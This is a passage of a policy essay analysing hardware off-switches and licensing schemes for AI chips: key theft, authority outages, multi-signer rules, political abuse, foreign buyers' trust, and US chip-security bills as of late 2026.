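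The consent argument has also weakened. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the service will show where each GPU is and that its records support audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. These customers will no longer be able to refuse tracking. But Fleet Intelligence only monitors GPUs, so NVIDIA can still say that it has not imposed a way to stop them.

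### Disabling the authority

An attacker who wants to halt many clusters can target the service that approves or licenses them. If each chip holds about five days' allowance, the attacker has to keep the service down for longer than that. Suppose a million GPUs depend on one authority and the attack lasts a week. The GPUs would be idle for at least two days, which is \$96 million of computing time at \$2 per GPU-hour. A criminal might demand a ransom somewhat below that amount, and a hostile government might not care about money.

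A deliberate outage is also worse than an accidental one because the attacker can choose when it happens. In Petrie's main off-switch design, a chip loses its allowance when it loses power, so a power cut during the attack would halt a cluster immediately.

The emergency routes Petrie proposes for network failures are useful only if the authority itself still works. If the attacker has wrecked the computers that sign licences, the authority needs a second signing site with a copy of the signing key.

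### Stealing or destroying the keys

Someone who steals the signing key can issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch no longer restrains anyone the thief supplies with them, but the thief can't use the key to halt anyone. Destroying every copy of the key eventually halts the chips permanently.

Keeping more copies of the key protects against its loss but makes theft more likely. Suppose that over five years an attacker has a 1% chance of destroying any given copy and a 1% chance of stealing it, independently for each copy. With three copies instead of one, the chance of losing them all falls from 1% to one in a million, but the chance that someone steals at least one rises from 1% to almost 3%.

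Petrie would encrypt the backups, which reduces the risk of theft, but somebody then has to protect the decryption key. Another option is to split the signing key into, say, five pieces, any three of which can rebuild it. A thief then needs three pieces, and the authority can still rebuild the key after losing two.

Petrie also recommends hardware security modules, which sign messages without revealing the key inside, so a thief can't easily copy it. But an intruder who takes over the computer connected to a module might still get the module to sign licences until somebody notices.

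If someone stole the authority's private key, the authority couldn't switch chips already in use to a new one, because the matching public key is part of their circuits. The thief could license those chips for as long as they lasted.

Petrie's answer is to use different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key unlocks only 5% of the chips. However, the authority then has 20 keys to protect. If each has a 1% chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

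$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

The expected share of chips affected is still 1%, but batches prevent a total loss unless the authority keeps all 20 keys in the same vault.

The mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering avoids this trade-off, since no outside party needs to operate it or can trigger it remotely. A saboteur inside the building could still set it off with a drill. If a faulty sensor design started causing false alarms, the isolation that keeps hackers out might also prevent the manufacturer from sending a fix.

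### Why more signers can mean more halts

Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the signing keys, so that one thief or corrupt official can't approve a forbidden training run alone. But a chip needs a licence to run, so each additional signature required gives another party the power to halt the chip, by refusing to sign or by going offline.

Suppose there are $n$ signers and a licence needs $k$ of them. An attacker must corrupt $k$ signers to get a wrongful approval. To block a licence, it is enough for $b$ signers to refuse, where

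$$b = n - k + 1.$$

With the number of signers fixed, each increase in $k$ makes wrongful approval harder by one signer and wrongful refusal easier by one:

| Signatures needed | Signers who must be corrupt to approve a forbidden run | Signers who can block an honest cluster | Chance that too few are online, if each is offline 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3% |
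| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.001% |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |

A majority rule such as three of five is better than a single signer on both counts. The outage figures assume that signers go offline independently, which is plausible if they use separate equipment.

Signers who refuse a licence for political reasons are unlikely to do so independently. If the five signers are governments and three belong to one alliance, that alliance can approve or block any licence. A rule that both the United States and China must sign would be worse for an operator in either country, since the rival government could stop the operator's chips by not signing.

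Requiring additional signatures protects operators when the document is an order to stop. In the hour-by-hour example, one hostile official couldn't have halted the cluster, because the order also needed a second body's signature. The same requirement would hurt the operator if it applied to a licence, because either body could block it by refusing to sign.

An authority could try to get both kinds of protection by renewing licences automatically and requiring several signatures to stop the renewals. But whoever runs the computers that renew the licences could switch them off. To prevent this, several independent computers would each need the power to renew alone, as in the table's one-of-five rule, and a thief would then need only one key to renew licences.

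### Refusing licences for political reasons

Petrie's off-switch paper treats who should approve licences as out of scope, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates. One of the paper's security goals is to prevent anyone from using the security blocks to stop legitimate work. However, its countermeasures cover thieves, saboteurs and broken connections, and do not address an authority that abuses its own power.

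Such an authority might refuse a company that had criticised the government, or slow a foreign rival's research during a trade dispute, and blame a fault rather than admit it. A dispute over satellite communications shows how hard such accusations could be to settle. According to Newsroom America, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, contends that restrictions on the country's Starshield network are hampering its drone defences, while SpaceX denies throttling the network.

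One safeguard would be to make the authority answer every request within a day, with either a licence or a signed refusal that gives the reason. An operator could take the refusal to court and treat silence as a breach. This might work well in a country with independent judges, but it would do much less for an operator whose licences came from a foreign government.

The baseline rulesets that Petrie and colleagues propose would reduce the damage for operators that only run approved models. They would do little for a company whose business is training large models, which is probably the more likely target.

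Other parts of these designs can also halt a chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installs a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months. Whoever signs the updates could stop every chip by withholding them. The interval is adjustable so that the authorities can shorten it in an emergency, but an authority could also cut it from three months to a day to gain leverage.

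Location rules create a similar power. If chips must confirm that they are near a trusted landmark (a server at a known place), the operator of the landmarks could stop all of a country's chips by switching off the landmarks near them. A treaty that carefully divided control over licences would have to divide control over updates and landmarks in the same way.

### Foreign buyers

NVIDIA warns that kill switches would damage trust in American technology, and foreign customers might buy other chips. In 2025, Chinese officials warned NVIDIA about tracking features and possible back doors, and stopped Chinese technology companies from buying its hardware. NVIDIA denies that its chips contain back doors, so suspicion alone can apparently reduce sales. This is weak evidence about buyers elsewhere, since China also has other reasons to favour its own chipmakers.

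Lost sales matter for safety as well as for NVIDIA's revenue. An off-switch can stop only the chips that contain it, and the governments most worried about the switch may be the ones that other countries most want to restrain. If those governments move to chips without a switch, it covers less of the world's computing, while the remaining customers still bear the risk of wrongful halts.

Inspection could reassure some of them. Petrie recommends auditing the final chip design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits to detect any back door added in the factory. If a tenth of the chips contained a back door, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. At \$31,000 per chip, the sample would cost about \$1.4 million.

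A back door in one chip per thousand would probably escape the same inspection, but it could stop only about 16 of the chips in a 16,384-chip cluster, and the operator could replace those. Inspection is therefore quite good at ruling out a secret way to halt a whole cluster, but it won't reassure a buyer who objects to the official halt mechanism.

Buyers may also fear that tracking will reveal their business. Location checks could be anonymous, with each chip proving that it is genuine and in a permitted country without revealing which chip it is. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

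Anonymity would also make it harder to single out one company, since the authority wouldn't know whose chip had replied, though it could still refuse a whole country. But anonymity would make a missing reply much less useful. If 1,000 chips stopped replying, investigators might see that the total was too low without knowing which warehouse to visit.

Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set the rules, so control could be shared and a foreign government could have a vote. How much this protects the buyer depends on the voting rule. If every state must sign each licence, the buyer's government can veto a licence but can't stop another state from refusing one, which is the outcome it fears. Under majority voting, it can be outvoted. It is fully protected only if its signature alone can license its chips, and then the switch doesn't restrain it at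 all.

### Detection or disablement in US bills

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under its main clauses, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted them illegally. Commerce could choose a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism, or on-site audits.

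The bill would also require Commerce to write a rule under which the Bureau of Industry and Security must receive a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. The rule would have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before the report is due. This is a fail-open rule, since none of the clauses that Rehman quotes would stop a chip from running.

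Commerce would have two years to assess stricter, "enhanced" mechanisms and, if it found any appropriate, up to two more years to require them. The committee's version permits Commerce to impose them, whereas an earlier version obliged it to. Another clause lets Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That record would support investigations, and a future licensing authority would need roughly the same list.

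By early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The package still had to pass, and its final wording could differ from the committee's version.

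The two bills that accompany it rely more on withholding sales and servicing. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, which affects only chips that buyers don't yet have. The MATCH Act would require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get US permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. Without servicing, the machines would eventually work badly or stop, so the US government would gain some power over equipment that Chinese companies have already bought. Withholding service would be a slow and unreliable off-switch, but it works on the same principle as an expiring licence.

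The Semiconductor Industry Association was objecting to detection when it called chip tracking potentially infeasible in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster reported in November that NVIDIA was more confident in private, but he says the company's representatives put nothing in writing. Foster co-sponsored the Chip Security Act and has an interest in its success, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for confirmation. But NVIDIA's decision later in November to make location checks compulsory for some customers makes his account more believable. A company's ability to locate its chips doesn't show that it could license them safely, because a licensing error stops a cluster, while a tracking error produces a false lead.

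The shutdown bill that James described in July 2026 would allow AI models, rather than chips, to be disabled. It exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, so companies wouldn't risk a shutdown by testing their own models.

A shutdown order is easier to contest than a missing licence, because the Department of Homeland Security has to act openly and the company keeps physical control of its cluster during the dispute. A network fault can't halt the cluster either, because it runs until someone obeys the order. But a company willing to pay the fines could keep running the cluster.

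Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and verification of that licence before the chip could connect. This would allow individual chips to be disabled, since a missing licence would be enough to keep one offline. The risk of abuse would depend on who issued the licences, how an operator could appeal, and whether a running chip had to stop when its licence expired.
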